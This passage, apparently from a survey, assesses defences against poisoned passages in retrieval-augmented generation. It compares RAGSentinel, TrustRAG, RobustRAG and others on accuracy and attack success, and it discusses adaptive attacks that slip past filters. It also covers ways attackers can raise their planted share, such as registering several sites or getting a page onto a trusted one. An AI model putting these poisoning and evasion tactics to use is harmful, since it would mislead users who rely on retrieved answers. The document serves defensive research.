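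If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, this group consists of exactly the honest passages whenever they are a majority. If its errors are limited and independent, the proof covers cases where at most a fifth of the passages are planted, and the chance of failure shrinks as the number of passages grows. In simulations with ten passages, planted passages rarely got into the group unless there were more than about three of them.

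On unattacked questions in the main tests with ten passages, the method never lowered a score by more than one point and often raised it. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, one false passage in first place reduced ordinary RAG's accuracy from 64 to 43 percent, and one in last place reduced it to 17 percent. The defended system scored 70 percent with no false passage and with one in either position. The benefit was smaller for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, where a false passage in first place lowered ordinary RAG from 67 to 59 percent and the defended system from 66 to 64 percent.

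These guarantees depend only on the relevant passages, and there may be few of them. Shen and colleagues found that between 19 and 31 percent of the passages in their question sets contained the right answer word for word, which is two or three passages in a typical top ten. Two or three planted passages could equal them in number, even though the other seven or eight were honest. To test attacks with several planted passages, the researchers first replaced the irrelevant passages with reworded relevant ones. Their method did well in that test, but the replacements had supplied the honest majority of relevant passages.

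*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether passages agree by comparing their effects on a model's internal state instead of on its answers. A separate model reads the question alone, then with each passage, and the system records how each passage changes that model's internal state. The system subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds a central point among the remaining differences that a few outliers can't move far. It then discards passages far from that point and keeps at most half of the original set.

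The proof that this filter removes every planted passage assumes that most passages are honest and that planted passages already lie far enough from honest ones in the model's internal representations. It doesn't show that planted passages will in fact be that far away. When two passages in ten were planted, attacks succeeded less than 14 percent of the time. When about four or more were planted, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly, even though four in ten still leaves an honest majority.

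### The price when nobody has planted anything

Quan and colleagues also ran five earlier defences on the same questions, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on each method's own paper. The table averages their results over three question sets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each test included one of Zou and colleagues' planted texts among ten passages.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy, nothing planted | Accuracy, one planted | Attack success |
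|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| InstructRAG | Model explains which passages help | 78% | 57% | 38% |
| CrAM | Model pays less attention to passages with low credibility scores | 73% | 57% | 34% |
| RobustRAG | Separate answers, then aggregation | 67% | 68% | 16% |
| AstuteRAG | Model reconciles passages with its memory | 75% | 69% | 16% |
| TrustRAG | Clustering, then a check against memory | 74% | 73% | 16% |
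| RAGSentinel | Outlier removal inside a separate model | 70% | 67% | 6% |

RAGSentinel has by far the lowest attack success rate, but TrustRAG gives more correct answers, even under attack. A system that discards at least half of its passages also loses good evidence, so it can avoid the attacker's answer and still miss the correct one.

Whether a defence is worth using therefore depends on how often attackers plant texts. On these averages, TrustRAG lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points when no text is planted and raises it by about 22.6 points when one is, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 6 percent of questions are attacked. The threshold is 26 percent for RAGSentinel and about a third for RobustRAG. These thresholds would be lower if the attacker's answer did more harm than an ordinary mistake.

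TrustRAG and AstuteRAG work partly because models can already answer many of the test questions without retrieval. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a false passage in first place lowered AstuteRAG's accuracy by 2 to 14 points on Natural Questions, depending on the model, but by 19 to 30 points on RealtimeQA, where models can answer fewer questions unaided. Xiang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B answered only 8 percent of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without any passages. People usually search for things the model can't already answer, so the RealtimeQA results are probably the better guide.

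### Limits on who can enter the top-k

Voting works only if the number of planted passages is limited, and voting does not itself limit that number. A system can try to do so by favouring certain sources or by capping how many passages each source may contribute.

There is little evidence that source priors work as a defence. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's reranker barely reduced the share of planted documents among the top five, even with accurate labels. In a further comparison, it was even less effective against planted documents with falsely elevated labels.

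Researchers disagree about using search rank as another signal. Xiang and colleagues don't use it because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues, who include some of the same people, argue that the top places are hard for attackers to reach because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. The version of their method for 50 passages repeatedly takes small samples that favour higher-ranked passages. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, attacks that planted instructions for the model succeeded about 1 percent of the time from the bottom place and 22 percent from the top.

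Each position seems right, but for different systems. It is hard to get a page about blood pressure to the top of a major search engine. But a retriever that ranks by similarity alone often puts planted text first, and on a subject nobody else has covered, the planted page may be the only candidate. Trusting rank would weaken the system in either of the last two cases.

A cap on each publisher seems more promising when combined with voting, though none of these papers tests such a cap. If no publisher can supply more than one passage in ten, an attacker needs four publishers to exceed the limit of three in the example above. The system would have to recognise when websites share an owner, since one person can easily register four.

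### Authors who know the defence

Bin Munir and colleagues rank attackers by how much they know about the defence. The weakest don't know that it exists, and those at the next level know its general design but not its settings. Stronger attackers also know which second embedding model it uses, and the strongest know everything. The researchers tested only the two weakest levels. On Natural Questions, attack success rose from 3 to 32 percent once attackers knew the design and varied their wording. The overlap check then caught almost nothing. Running the memory check on every passage cut attack success to 15 percent and raised accuracy by 18 points, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

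RAGSentinel resisted attack better in Quan and colleagues' tests. Three attacks designed around its algorithm raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from about 8 percent to at most 11 percent. But the attackers could only select among candidate texts and had no access to the filtering model. The default filtering model is publicly available, so a real attacker might guess which one is in use. Quan and colleagues call defending against an attacker with direct access to the model an open problem.

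In 2025, Shen and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade their contradiction checker. A top-ranked planted passage stayed in the selected group for 72 percent of questions, up from 61 percent, but accuracy did not fall. Text vague enough to avoid contradicting the honest passages was also less persuasive. A defence that fails to remove a planted text can still help by making the attacker weaken it.

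Xiang and colleagues' guarantee needs no such test, because it covers every possible text. An attacker who knows the method can get around it only by placing more passages in the results.

Existing defences may work less well against newer attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that four of them failed to stop CorruptRAG, which plants a single text. Lu and colleagues left controlled tests of defences against ToxicRAG's invented stories to future work. These stories resemble ordinary prose, so a defence that stops cruder texts may not stop them.

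Filters also change the mix of planted texts that reach a reader. Suppose that 95 of every 100 planted texts are crude and 5 are subtle, and that a filter removes 97 percent of the crude ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. About three crude texts and four subtle ones get through. The filter has removed 93 percent of the planted texts, but most of those that remain are subtle. Attackers who learn that subtle texts are more likely to get through will write more of them.

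Source limits create a similar incentive to take over trusted sites. If a system gives a site a reliability of 0.95, a claim from that site has a likelihood ratio of 19. Seven independent sites, each with a reliability of 0.6, have a joint ratio of 1.5⁷, or about 17. An attacker who gets one page onto the trusted site can therefore outweigh seven honest sites. The attacker may not need to break in if the trusted site accepts sponsored articles or outside contributors.

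### True documents that tell one side

The documents planted in these experiments contained false answers or instructions. None of the experiments tested selective disclosure, but the way the defences work suggests that most would do little against it. An overlap filter may catch a page written too obviously for one query, but its score doesn't depend on how many results the author left out. A memory check can't recover a failed trial that never appeared in the training data, and it may discard a new finding because it contradicts an old one.

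Methods that look for agreement could make matters worse. Suppose a search returns ten genuine, independent reports on the supplement, seven favourable and three unfavourable, each from a source with r = 0.8. If nothing else influenced the selection, the correct likelihood ratio is 4⁴, or 256. A system that keeps the largest consistent group passes on only the seven favourable reports, so the model that writes the answer gets no sign of disagreement. A reader who takes those seven at face value gets 4⁷, or 16,384, which is 64 times too high. Telling the model how many passages the system removed, and what they claimed, would avoid much of this error.

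Limits on how many places each source can fill are the main exception, because they don't depend on anyone having lied. If each sponsor gets only one place, the supplement's maker can't fill the top ten with its best trials, real or invented. The maker would still choose which trial to show, unless each registered trial had a reserved place.
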